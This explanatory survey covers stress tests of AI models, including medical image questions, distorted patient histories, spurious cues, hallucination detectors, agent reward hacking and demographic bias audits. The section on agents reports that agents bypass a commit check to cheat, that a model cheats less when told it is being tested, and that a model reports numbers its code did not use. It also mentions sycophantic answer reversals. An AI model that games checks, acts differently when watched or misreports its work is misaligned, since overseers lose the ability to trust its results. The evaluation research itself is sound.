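Newer models accept text and images together, so testers can also check whether a model needs the image to answer. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), mostly at Microsoft, ran six stress tests on models that answer multiple-choice questions about medical cases. The first test used questions from the medical journals *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. Each question pairs a short case description with one or more images, and the researchers compared the models' accuracy with and without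 the images.

| Model | NEJM, with image | NEJM, without | JAMA, with image | JAMA, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% | 67.6% | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80.9% | 67.0% | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% | 65.0% | 84.8% | 74.9% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 75.9% | 66.5% | 80.5% | 78.4% |
| GPT-4o | 66.9% | 37.3% | 69.9% | 68.9% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 33.2% | 25.3% | 38.2% | 32.6% |

These results reflect the questions more than the models. If the description mentions a fever, a productive cough and pain on breathing, a doctor could also guess pneumonia without the X-ray. The scores show that a model can get over 80% on the JAMA questions while barely using the images, so a high score is poor evidence that it can read them.

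The second test therefore used only 175 NEJM questions that clinicians judged impossible to answer without the image. Many consisted of little more than "What is the diagnosis?" GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the image and 37.7% without it. Guessing among five options would give 20%, or 35 right answers, but GPT-5 got 66 without the image, far too many to be luck. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 did about as well without the image, at 37.1% and 37.7%.

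GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it usually refused to answer, which the test counts as an error. A hospital might prefer a refusal to a guess. The prompt told the models to reply only with one of the options, so the ones that guessed were following instructions, but that doesn't explain how they guessed so well.

In their third test, Gu and colleagues changed the order of the answer options. Without the image, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 37.7% to 32.0%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 37.1% to 33.1%, and o3's from 37.7% to 31.4%. The researchers take this as a sign that the models had learned where right answers tend to appear. With the image, however, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 66.3% to 70.9%. They suggest that this was either chance or a sign that wrong options distract a model less when it can see the image. GPT-5 lost ten right answers without the image and gained eight with it. These changes are similar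 in size, so if chance could explain the gain, it could also explain the loss. All the models lost accuracy without the image, but their results are not independent because they answered the same 175 questions.

The fourth test, which is more informative, replaced the wrong options with answers from other questions. When all four were replaced, GPT-5's score without the image dropped to 20%, the same as guessing. The original wrong options must have helped it. Exam writers choose wrong answers that resemble the right one, so a good test-taker can sometimes work out which option the others were based on. The models may also have seen these questions during training, since many are available online, and recognised the set of options. The test cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

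With the image, replacing the wrong options had the opposite effect and raised GPT-5's score from 66.3% to 90.9%. This test was easier because irrelevant options are easier to rule out, but the result also shows that the model uses the image. Without it, the new options gave no clue to the answer, and GPT-5 scored 20%.

In another version, the researchers replaced one wrong option with "Unknown". Accuracy rose by about five to eight points, and they concluded that the models treated "Unknown" as a wrong answer that was easy to rule out, not as a way to abstain. The gain fits that conclusion, because removing one of five options raises the expected accuracy of random guessing from 20% to 25%.

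The fifth test is close to a counterfactual pair. For 40 questions, the researchers kept the text and swapped the image for one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's score fell from 83.3% to 51.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%, while GPT-4o's hardly changed. Gu and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to associate particular images with particular answers. They acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to interpret, which would lower the scores even if the models used no shortcut. Counting how often a model gave the old answer would help separate these explanations, because a model that was merely confused by a difficult image should spread its mistakes over all the wrong options. Even after the swap, GPT-5 chose the correct answer for the new image about half the time, well above chance.

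For the last test, the researchers read the models' step-by-step reasoning on about 100 questions. In some cases, the model gave the right answer but described details of an image it never received. In others, it had the image but reasoned from features that were not there. A doctor who relied on such an explanation to check the answer would be misled. Some of the published examples came from asking GPT-5 to explain its answer afterwards, so they may not reflect how it reached that answer.

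Gu and colleagues also found that newer models did better than older ones in the stress tests, which they regard as a real but modest gain in ability. Companies have since replaced the models in the study with stronger ones, so its percentages describe the systems of 2025. The flaws it found in the NEJM and JAMA questions do not depend on the model, so anyone who tests newer models on the same questions will have to allow for them.

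### Histories as patients tell them

Exam questions also present the facts in a clear order, which patients seldom do. Shen, Wu and Yu (2026), in *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, gave seven language models 240 cases, each in a tidy version and an altered one. They used six kinds of alteration, with 40 cases for each: irrelevant detail, everyday wording, contradictions between the patient's account and the findings, emotional language, a jumbled order of events, and a change in the patient's demographic group. The three researchers work at one university and one hospital in Zhejiang, China, and cases from one place may not match how patients talk elsewhere.

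The models performed similarly on the tidy versions of the cases, and five of the seven got 39 of 40 right on a task that asked which problem was most urgent. Their results varied widely on the altered versions. The table shows how often each model abandoned a judgement it had got right when the patient's account contradicted the clinical findings.

| Model | Correct judgements reversed |
|---|---|
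| Qwen3-32B, compressed | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek | 5.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | 15.0% |
| GPT-5 | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, with medical training | 50.0% |

In one case, blood tests pointed to liver damage from alcohol, but the patient firmly denied drinking. GPT-5 made the right diagnosis from the tidy version of the case and dropped it after the denial. It reversed nine judgements, five of them on cases where DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max all stayed correct. Shen and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings had made GPT-5 too agreeable, but they did not test this, and the models differ in many other ways. The numbers are also small, and the difference between GPT-5 and DeepSeek has a *p*-value of 0.039, which is weak evidence when a study compares several models on several tasks.

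Emotional language affected the models in opposite directions. The researchers scored each answer with an index that combines how much relevant information it contains, how little irrelevant information, and how concise it is. When patients described their symptoms emotionally, GPT-5's score fell by 39%, from 6.53 to 3.98, while DeepSeek's rose by 25% and Gemini 3 Pro's by 40%. When the cases contained irrelevant detail, GPT-5 scored highest of all the models and lost only 2% compared with the tidy cases. A hospital that tested only one kind of alteration could therefore pick the wrong model for its patients.

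The compressed model, which stores its internal numbers at lower precision to save memory, reversed the fewest judgements. Shen and colleagues argue that this stability is false, because the model's index under irrelevant detail was only 1.06, compared with 4.98 for GPT-5. They are right that stability can mislead, since a model that gave every case the same answer would never reverse a judgement. But on the urgency task this model was right in 39 of 40 tidy cases and reversed only one of those judgements under stress. The researchers also blame compression for the low index, although they compared the model with Qwen3-Max rather than the uncompressed Qwen3-32B, so the difference may have come from the choice of model.

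The two Qwen3-8B models allow a cleaner comparison, because the only difference between them is that one was trained further on medical texts. That training made the model less stable. It reversed 14 of 28 correct judgements when patients contradicted the findings, while the original reversed 9 of 33. Under stress, it also reversed 29.4% of its correct judgements of urgency, compared with 21.1% for the original. Its index under irrelevant detail was 0.64, the lowest of all seven models.

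The difference in reversals under contradiction is not conclusive on its own. If the two models were equally stable and their cases independent, a gap at least that large would arise by chance roughly 7% of the time. The other measures differ in the same direction, which makes the finding more credible for this model. Shen and colleagues write that medical training "systematically" degraded stability, but they tested one small model with one set of training texts. A developer who adapts a model to medicine has good reason to repeat the stress tests afterwards, though this study doesn't show that the adaptation always does harm.

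## What have they caught in general-purpose language models and agents?

Some of the medical models dropped a correct diagnosis when the patient contradicted it. A patient's account is at least evidence, but general-purpose language models can also change their answers because of features irrelevant to the correct answer. These include the grammatical pattern of a question, the position of an option in a list, the length of an answer and the user's stated opinion. The table gives a counterfactual pair for each, the first two from published research and the last two invented.

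| Cue | First version | Second version | What a sound model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical pattern | "Where is Paris located?" | "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" | Answers "France" only to the first |
| Option position | A question about radiators, with "heat" as option A | The same question, with "heat" as option B | Chooses "heat" both times |
| Answer length | A short right answer next to a short wrong one, for the model to grade | The same answers, with the wrong one padded to 200 words | Prefers the right answer both times |
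| User's opinion | "Is 91 a prime number?" | "I'm fairly sure 91 is prime. Is it?" | Says no both times, since 91 = 7 × 13 |

The answer should change only in the Paris pair, which keeps the cue but removes the meaning. In the other pairs, the cue changes and the meaning stays the same.

Length matters most when one model grades another's answers. Developers often train language models with a *reward model*, which scores answers in place of a human rater. If the raters it learned from liked thorough answers, it may reward length even when the extra words add nothing. It may also reward agreement if those raters liked answers that agreed with them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too agreeable.

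### Option position

The radiator question comes from *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), which gave it to a small model, Phi-3-mini, with the options in four different orders. The model chose option A every time, so it was right only when "heat" came first. Because "heat" came first in the original order, an ordinary test would have counted the question as solved.

When the correct answer, "heat", was not at A, the model still gave it 44%, 44% and 32% of the probability it divided among the options, and the option at A got the rest. This fits a conjecture by Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, cited in *Bits or permutations?* (2026), that order matters when a model is unsure between its top two or three choices.

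Stronger models are unsure less often. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka reported accuracy gaps of roughly 13% to 75% when they reordered the answer options. A 2026 study that *Bits or permutations?* also cites could detect position bias only when a model's accuracy was between about 60% and 95%. Above that range, a model makes too few errors for a bias to show.

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) found no position bias in eight models on 1,037 questions from the American law-school admission test. Shuffling the options changed the outcome on 0.5% to 6.2% of questions for the strongest models and on 25% to 30% for small ones. The small models gained about as many right answers as they lost, which the paper interprets as random variation. This is weak evidence, because if right answers were spread evenly over the letters, a model that favoured A would also gain as many as it lost. Stronger evidence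 is that the models' choices did not depart significantly from an even spread over the letters.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) found position bias in every reward model it tested, including very strong ones. One model heavily favoured the last option, and the others preferred the first option to the last. Removing information about position from the models' internal activity reduced the bias in many cases but did not eliminate it.

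### Sentence structure and subject area

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied the grammatical cue. They define a *syntactic template* as a sequence of parts of speech that recurs often in the training data. "Where is Paris located?" has the pattern adverb, verb, name, verb. If questions with this pattern are mostly about geography, a model can learn to answer with a country whenever the pattern appears. A template τ is spuriously predictive in a subject area *d* when its share of the data in that area, P(τ | *d*), is much larger than its share of the whole dataset, P(τ).

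The researchers first planted such a link. They took facts about places, people, organisations and creative works from a database derived from Wikipedia, and gave each kind of fact its own template. For example, sentences that said which country a place was in used the wording "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with". The researchers then trained three sizes of OLMo-2, an open language model, on 21,606 such examples.

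To separate sentence structure from subject, they put the same facts into templates from other subjects. For example, they might put a place and its country into the template for a creative work and its genre. They also reworded each template in four ways. The table shows how often the models completed the sentence with the expected name, first in the usual template and then in one from another subject.

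| Wording | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 93% → 42% | 92% → 51% | 94% → 40% |
| Synonyms | 91% → 40% | 91% → 43% | 93% → 42% |
| Antonyms | 90% → 41% | 90% → 49% | 93% → 56% |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 24% → 25% | 22% → 27% | 13% → 24% |
| Paraphrase with a new structure | 53% → 44% | 75% → 63% | 84% → 50% |

Accuracy on the original wording fell by 41 to 54 points, and it fell most for the largest model. The antonym row shows that the models' answers depended little on meaning, since the models gave the same name at least 90% of the time when the sentence said roughly the opposite.

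The sentences in the random-words row have the same sequence of parts of speech as the originals, so a model that relied on that sequence alone should have completed them just as well. The models completed them in at most 24% of cases, which means they also needed recognisable wording. Answering "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" is therefore an unusually extreme example.

The design also makes a large drop likely. Shaib and colleagues kept the sentences neutral so that no word would reveal the subject. If a sentence says only that Paris has an established relationship with something, the template is the main clue that the answer should be a country. The experiment shows that models learn to use such a clue, but not that they would follow it over the wording of a clear question.

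The researchers next looked for the same link in models that other people had trained. They used FlanV2, a collection of training examples from many tasks set in fixed templates, and treated each task as a subject area. They had no record of which templates each example had appeared in, so they inferred this from the model's answers. They counted a template as familiar for an example if the model got the example right with it, and as unfamiliar otherwise. They then repeated the test with reworded templates.

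| Model | Tweet sentiment, synonyms | Whether one sentence follows from another, synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 85% → 48% | 61% → 46% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% → 44% | 53% → 22% |
| GPT-4o | 69% → 36% | 44% → 21% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 33% → 33% | 84% → 81% |

Only OLMo-2 is known to have trained on these two tasks. Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative because they could not confirm that either model had seen FlanV2, so they cannot attribute a drop in scores to a link learned from that dataset. They suggest that Llama-4's nearly unchanged scores reflect memorised examples. They did not test reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

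Some of the drop also comes from how the templates were sorted. A template counts as unfamiliar because the model failed with it, and a close rewording will often fail too, whatever the reason. By Shaib and colleagues' own criteria, a model that relies on sentence structure should also do well on antonyms and random words in familiar templates. On tweets, OLMo-2 scored 46% with antonyms and 15% with random words, which is closer to their description of a model that relies on particular words. The planted link is much better evidence than the detected one.

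### Confident errors that detectors miss

Developers try to catch a language model's false statements, or hallucinations, with detectors that check for signs of uncertainty, such as probability spread over many possible next words. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these detectors still work when the error comes from a spurious correlation.

They invented 20,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city, and linked surnames to these attributes with an adjustable strength ρ. With probability ρ, a person got the value assigned to their surname, and otherwise a random one. If an attribute has K possible values, the share of people who match their surname is

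ρ + (1 − ρ)/K

With 100 possible birth cities, this share is 1% when ρ is 0 and about 90% when ρ is 0.9.

The researchers then trained small language models on descriptions of half of these people. Some detectors worked well at ρ = 0, but most failed at ρ = 0.9. The same happened with SmolLM2, an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters, after further training on the invented people. Detectors that used the model's internal activity instead of its output probabilities also got worse. The researchers also trained models to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar people. This training became less effective as ρ rose, and larger models did no better.

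For example, suppose nine in ten people named Petrov were born in Moscow, and a user asks where a Petrov who was not in the training data was born. "Moscow" is a good guess, so high confidence is justified. But the model has no information that distinguishes a Petrov born in Moscow from one born elsewhere, so it will be equally confident about both. A detector based on confidence therefore cannot separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

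For existing models, Wang and colleagues used SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They estimated the strength of each association by counting the Wikipedia articles that mention both the subject of the question and the subject of the model's answer, then dividing by the number that mention at least one of them. If 100 articles mention both and 500 mention at least one, the score is 0.2.

As this score rose, models expressed more confidence and gave the same answer in more of their ten runs. Repeated sampling is good at exposing occasional failures, but it would therefore miss many of these more consistent ones. On two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, every detector did worse as the score rose, and most were barely better than guessing where the association was strongest. The researchers used GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3 through an API, which prevented them from running most of the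 detectors, so they measured only stated confidence and agreement between runs.

Wikipedia articles also mention two things together when they are truly linked, so the score does not isolate spurious correlations. The detectors' failure is the more important result, because they are supposed to separate right answers from wrong ones however strong the association is. Higher confidence alone would be unsurprising, since a model should be surer of well-documented facts. A developer who uses a detector should test it separately on questions with a strong but misleading association, such as those about a person whose name suggests the wrong country.

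### Easy questions in late 2026

Newer models make far fewer mistakes on simple questions. The five best in *Humanity's First Exam* were nearly always right on a single try, but Kelly and colleagues found that their average fell to 86% when a question counted only if the model answered all four variants correctly four times each.

The stricter score is very sensitive to occasional errors. The researchers ran each question six times and calculated the chance that four of those runs, picked at random, would all be right. If *c* of the six are right, this chance is C(*c*, 4)/C(6, 4), where C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to pick four runs from *n*. A single error therefore reduces the score for that question from 1 to 5/15, or one third. They then multiplied the scores of the four variants.

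| Model | Single try | All variants, four times each | The same, maths and symbols | The same, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 96.0% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 92.5% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
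| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% | 70.8% | 30.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 46.5% | 4.1% |

If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were spread randomly across the questions, it would get 16 answers in a row right only about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). It reached 92.4% because most of its errors fall on the same few questions, which it fails almost every time. Across all 18 models tested, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on every run and half from questions it failed only sometimes.

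Models also tend to fail on the same variants. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant produced 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, while the other three together produced 11. The shared failure suggests a common cause, which could be a shortcut or difficulty with that picture. If the cause were underspecification, you would expect different models to fail on different variants.

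In 8% of wrong answers, the model answered the familiar version of a question or accepted a false premise, which is the clearest sign of a shortcut. For example, it gave the textbook solution to a well-known riddle even though the researchers had changed a key condition. Most of the wrong answers were visual errors, mainly misjudged positions and directions or miscounted objects. An AI judge assigned these causes, and a second AI judge agreed in 84% of cases.

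More reasoning helps much less with vision than with text. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high lifted its strict score from 55.1% to 97.5% on maths and symbols, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. This is consistent with the model misreading pictures, since reasoning cannot recover a detail the model missed.

Other tests also find that vision is the weak point. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) examined 8,573 failed attempts at intuitive visual puzzles and attributed 53% to perception. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), all eight models failed 461 of 2,876 questions (16%) on each of three runs, including 61.8% of the counting questions. The researchers later added GPT-6 Astra, which ranked first or tied for first in 14 of the 21 abilities. Misleading cues cause some visual errors, as SpuriVerse showed, but a model can also miscount keys on a ring just because they overlap.

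For every family in *Humanity's First Exam*, four people answered one of the questions without a calculator or other tools. They were right 90.8% of the time, which is lower than the best models' single-try scores. Kelly and colleagues did not ask people to answer all the variants repeatedly, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86%.

### Agents that avoid the work

Prasad and colleagues found with *BAITBENCH* that agents often reward hack when a task allows it. Having a shortcut available may also affect how hard an agent tries. Researchers could test this by giving an agent the same hard task with and without a shortcut, but a few dozen runs would be weak evidence even if, for example, the agent abandoned 12 of 17 runs within three minutes with the shortcut and 6 of 19 without it.

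The difference is 39 percentage points, but with so few runs the 95% confidence interval extends from about 9 to 69. If the shortcut had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur about 4% of the time. If one of the 12 abandoned runs had lasted longer, that probability would be about 9%. The result would also cover only one task, so it would justify a larger experiment but not a conclusion about how agents generally behave.

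*separating cheating and aversion in task gaming* reports an experiment with 100 runs in each condition. The agent had to commit a change to a codebase, but an automatic check blocked the commit because of 258 existing errors. *why do models task game* describes what appears to be the same task, in which an agent can cheat by bypassing the check without fixing all the errors.

The agent started a genuine repair in 1 run in 100 when the instructions promised credit only for a complete solution, and in 41 in 100 when they promised partial credit. The researchers never delivered any reward. In both conditions, 12 runs committed a workaround. Because the agent started far more repairs without cheating any less, a test that counts only abandoned runs cannot show how often an agent will cheat.

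Agents may also behave differently when they are told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (November 2026), peralice added one line to a task designed to tempt agents to cheat, saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison used only one task.

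The post comes from Goodhart Labs, which is developing a benchmark of such tasks. Across the whole benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. Some of Fable 5.2's cheating was hard to spot. The automatic graders flagged runs in which its explanations looked honest, and peralice at first suspected the graders were at fault, but a closer look at the code showed that it used different numbers from the ones Fable 5.2 had reported.

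## How do stress tests reveal bias against groups of people?

A model that uses a patient's sex as a cue harms some people more than others, while one that tends to pick option A inconveniences all its users about equally. Testers look for bias against groups in two main ways. A *group comparison* is a stratified evaluation that compares error rates between groups, such as women and men. A *swap test* is a contrastive evaluation that changes only a person's name, sex or ethnicity.

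A model can pass either test and fail the other. In this invented example, a hospital tests two models on 100 women and 100 men who all need urgent care. Half of each group have chest pain and half have stomach pain.

Model A misses only 10 women with chest pain and 10 men with stomach pain, one in five of each group. When the hospital swaps the sex in every record, the model catches those 20 but misses 20 others, so 40 of the 200 answers change. Model B ignores sex and looks for one textbook symptom, which 90 of the men and 70 of the women have. Swapping the sex changes none of its answers.

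| | Men missed | Women missed | Answers that change when the sex is swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Model B | 10% | 30% | 0% |

A real model has shown a pattern similar to model A's. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) made 9,346 pairs of cases from a Boston hospital's emergency records, changing the patient's sex and first name, and asked five language models to rate the urgency. When DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the two versions differently, it gave the woman the less urgent rating 2.15 times as often as the man. Yet women and men with the same rating were later admitted to hospital at nearly the same rate, so the model's ratings were almost equally well calibrated for both sexes.

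Group comparisons can also conflict. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women have a disease, and a model catches 80% of the sick people in each group and wrongly flags 20% of the healthy ones. Its error rates are equal, but 40 of the 50 men it flags are ill, compared with 16 of the 32 women, so a flag is much less reliable for a woman. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that when the groups differ in how common the disease is, it is mathematically impossible for a model to have both equal error rates and equal calibration, except in very restrictive cases. The tester has to decide which matters more.

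### Why deleting the attribute is not enough

A model can learn a shortcut based on a group attribute from its training labels. If nurses have underrated women's chest pain and a developer trains a model on their ratings, being a woman predicts a lower rating, so the model learns to use sex in place of the symptoms. A poorly chosen label can have a similar effect. The health-risk algorithm studied by Obermeyer and colleagues, for example, used the cost of care as a measure of illness.

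Newer models have the same problem as Amazon's hiring tool, which could infer gender without applicants' names. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, took anonymised résumés and added membership of an alumni network, either from a historically Black college such as Morehouse or a mostly white one such as Emory. This line alone biased the models' decisions. The bias shrank when the researchers neutralised a pattern in the models' internal activity that they had linked to race using separate data. This suggests that the models were inferring race, not just responding to differences in the colleges' prestige.

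Deleting personal details can also make a swap test meaningless. In *EQUITRIAGE*, removing the patient's name, age and sex reduced Gemini-3-Flash's rate of changed ratings from 11.7% to 0.5%, about the same as running one prompt twice. Without those details, the two versions should be identical, so a model would pass even if it guessed the patient's sex from a list of medicines. A group comparison could still expose the resulting errors.

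Showing that a model can guess someone's background does not prove that it uses the guess. *Beyond the Name* (2026) makes this distinction in a study where background was often still recoverable from résumés without names.

### Gender Shades

The best-known comparison between groups tested three commercial programs that labelled faces as female or male. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) found that light-skinned people made up about 80% and 86% of two existing photo collections, so they assembled a more balanced collection of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The table shows the programs' error rates.

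| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Splitting the results by sex or skin type alone would have understated the problem. IBM's error rate was 20.3% for all women and 22.4% for all darker-skinned people, but 34.7% for darker-skinned women.

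The European photographs tended to be sharper, but this doesn't fully explain the gap. The South African photographs were similar in resolution to one another and included people of many skin types, and on these alone the three programs' error rates for darker-skinned women were still 23.8%, 36.0% and 33.1%. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that the training data may have contained too few faces with similar features or styles. If so, the programs were biased without necessarily using a shortcut.

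All three companies released new versions within seven months. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, retested them and found that the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the original study had not tested, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for this group. The contrast suggests that naming the companies prompted them to act, although Amazon and Kairos had no earlier results on these photographs to compare with. The retest used the same photographs as the original study, so it may overstate how much the programs improved on other faces.

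### Audits of medical advice

Swap tests are easy to run on language models because changing a patient's background takes only a few words. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected over 1.7 million recommendations. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), the models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models recommended mental-health assessments about six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ groups as for others.

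In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with 500 cases and found that GPT-5 was no better than GPT-4o. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, GPT-5 recommended mental-health screening every time, while GPT-4o recommended it 41% to 73% of the time.

However, the differences do not always go in the same direction. For *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs’ clinical decision-making for dizziness*, Tessler, Omar and colleagues collected 2.04 million responses from 12 models to 100 invented cases. Describing the patient as a Black transgender woman made a mental-health referral 12.2 percentage points less likely, and describing the patient as low-income made a brain scan 4 percentage points more likely. The gaps were largest in ambiguous cases and shrank when cases included clearer diagnostic information.

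Harmless rewording can change almost as many of a model's answers as swapping a person's gender. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they reworded one sentence instead, it changed 14.1%. They also reanalysed an earlier study of medical models and found that only 5 of 120 tests showed a significantly larger effect than rewording did. But the same method found clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from their biographies.

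The direction of the changes is better evidence of bias than their number, as in the paired-application tests by Arcuschin and colleagues. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Nemotron-3-Super changed the largest share of ratings, 43.8%, but barely favoured either sex. DeepSeek's two-to-one tilt is much harder to explain as general instability.

A similar problem affects an audit of children's emergency care. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) added one line about the patient to 352 real cases and found that 5% to 41% of urgency ratings changed, depending on the model. But they compared these ratings with ratings of cases that had no such line. For one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, stating that the child was white changed 15.9% of ratings and stating that the child was Black changed 19.0%, so most of the effect came from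 adding a line at all. The family's language made a clearer difference, with the model raising the urgency in 17.1% of cases if the family needed an interpreter and in 4.8% if they spoke English.

The largest recent audit of pain treatment found no consistent bias. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, compared 17 models in 24 configurations, using six cases they prepared and 50 written by clinicians. None of 1,386 comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The choice of model and settings mattered far more. Depending on that choice, the same white male patient received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses.

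### Audits of hiring decisions

Hiring audits test models the way economists test employers, by submitting matching résumés under different names. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications each for real job postings. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, invited applicants with typically white names to an interview 2.12 percentage points more often than those with typically Black names. A large field experiment had found a gap of 1.6 points among human employers. Every newer model showed either no significant gap or a gap of up to 3.01 points in favour of Black applicants. Most of the newer models also favoured women. The comparison with older models relies on GPT-3.5-turbo alone, so it provides little evidence of how common the earlier bias was.

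Realistic detail can bring out bias that a simple test misses. Karvonen and Marks told models not to discriminate, which worked when the prompt contained little besides the résumé. But when they added a company's name and a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, consistently in favour of Black and female candidates.

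In medicine, extra detail reduced the differences, probably because it was a different kind of detail than in hiring. A clearer symptom helps settle the diagnosis, whereas a description of company culture doesn't help identify the better candidate, and a stricter cutoff may make strong candidates borderline. Both results make sense if bias mainly affects borderline decisions, but neither study tested this directly.

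The result also depends on what the model has to decide. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, using about 1.49 million requests. Every model's average salary estimate was higher for men, by 0.98% to 2.82%, whether the model acted as an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. Some of this gap came from wording, because the men's résumés had adjectives such as "decisive" and the women's had ones such as "empathetic". When the researchers made the adjectives the same on 300 résumés, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models in the ordinary recruiter role, but in only one of four in the senior expert role.

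Another audit, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), found little bias in five models from 2026. It sent them 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and emergency care, and none of its 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. Being listed first helped a candidate about as much as any demographic difference it measured, or more. When candidates differed only in name, the models ranked them equal every time, and when asked what the request was for, they usually recognised a fairness test. The researchers therefore hid the comparison among applicants of varying quality. The models then volunteered that the request was a fairness test only about 2% of the time, and there was still no significant difference between groups.

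### When is a group difference legitimate?

Some differences between groups are medically justified. A doctor should consider pregnancy in a woman with stomach pain, so a model that gave men and women the same advice in every case would be unsafe. *EQUITRIAGE* left out pregnancy-related cases and did not swap the patient's sex in 22 other cases that depended on it. Aljohani and colleagues separate race, insurance and housing, which should not affect urgency on their own, from details such as a recent hospital stay, which might.

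It is harder to decide whether a model's use of a group attribute is biased when the attribute is only statistically informative. Suppose a disease affects 2% of one group and 1% of another, and a symptom is ten times as common in people who have the disease as in people who don't. A patient with the symptom then has a 17% chance of having the disease in the first group and a 9% chance in the second. A model that uses the group will be more accurate, but a swap test will flag it.

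According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, neither clinical reasoning nor established guidelines supported the extra mental-health assessments. Someone could argue that some groups have higher rates of depression, but recommending screening in 100% of cases looks more like a reaction to the label than a modest adjustment for risk.

This argument is weaker in hiring. An employer can require a skill or the right to work, but should check whether the applicant has it instead of guessing from her background. Gao and colleagues argue that favouring either group fails the basic requirement of equal treatment, so the newer models' preference for Black applicants is also a fault. In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells screening software, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black, female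 and older applicants.

A tester can settle part of the dispute in advance by having doctors or lawyers list which attributes may affect which decisions. Checking that the model still responds to relevant facts also helps. When Aljohani and colleagues added that a child was having a seizure, their most stable model raised the urgency in every case, so it was not ignoring the added line.

Comparing error rates between groups avoids some of this argument, since nobody has a legitimate reason to want more mistakes about darker-skinned women. But it requires correct answers to check the model against. If those answers come from nurses who underrated women's pain, a model that copies the nurses will seem equally accurate for both sexes.

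### Small groups and ambiguous names

Results for small subgroups are unreliable. Microsoft's program made no mistakes on the lighter-skinned South African women in *Gender Shades*, but there were only about 27 of them. A program with a true error rate of 10% would get all 27 right about 6% of the time. The main result is much more reliable because the full collection included about 270 darker-skinned women, which gives IBM's 34.7% error rate a margin of error of roughly six percentage points.

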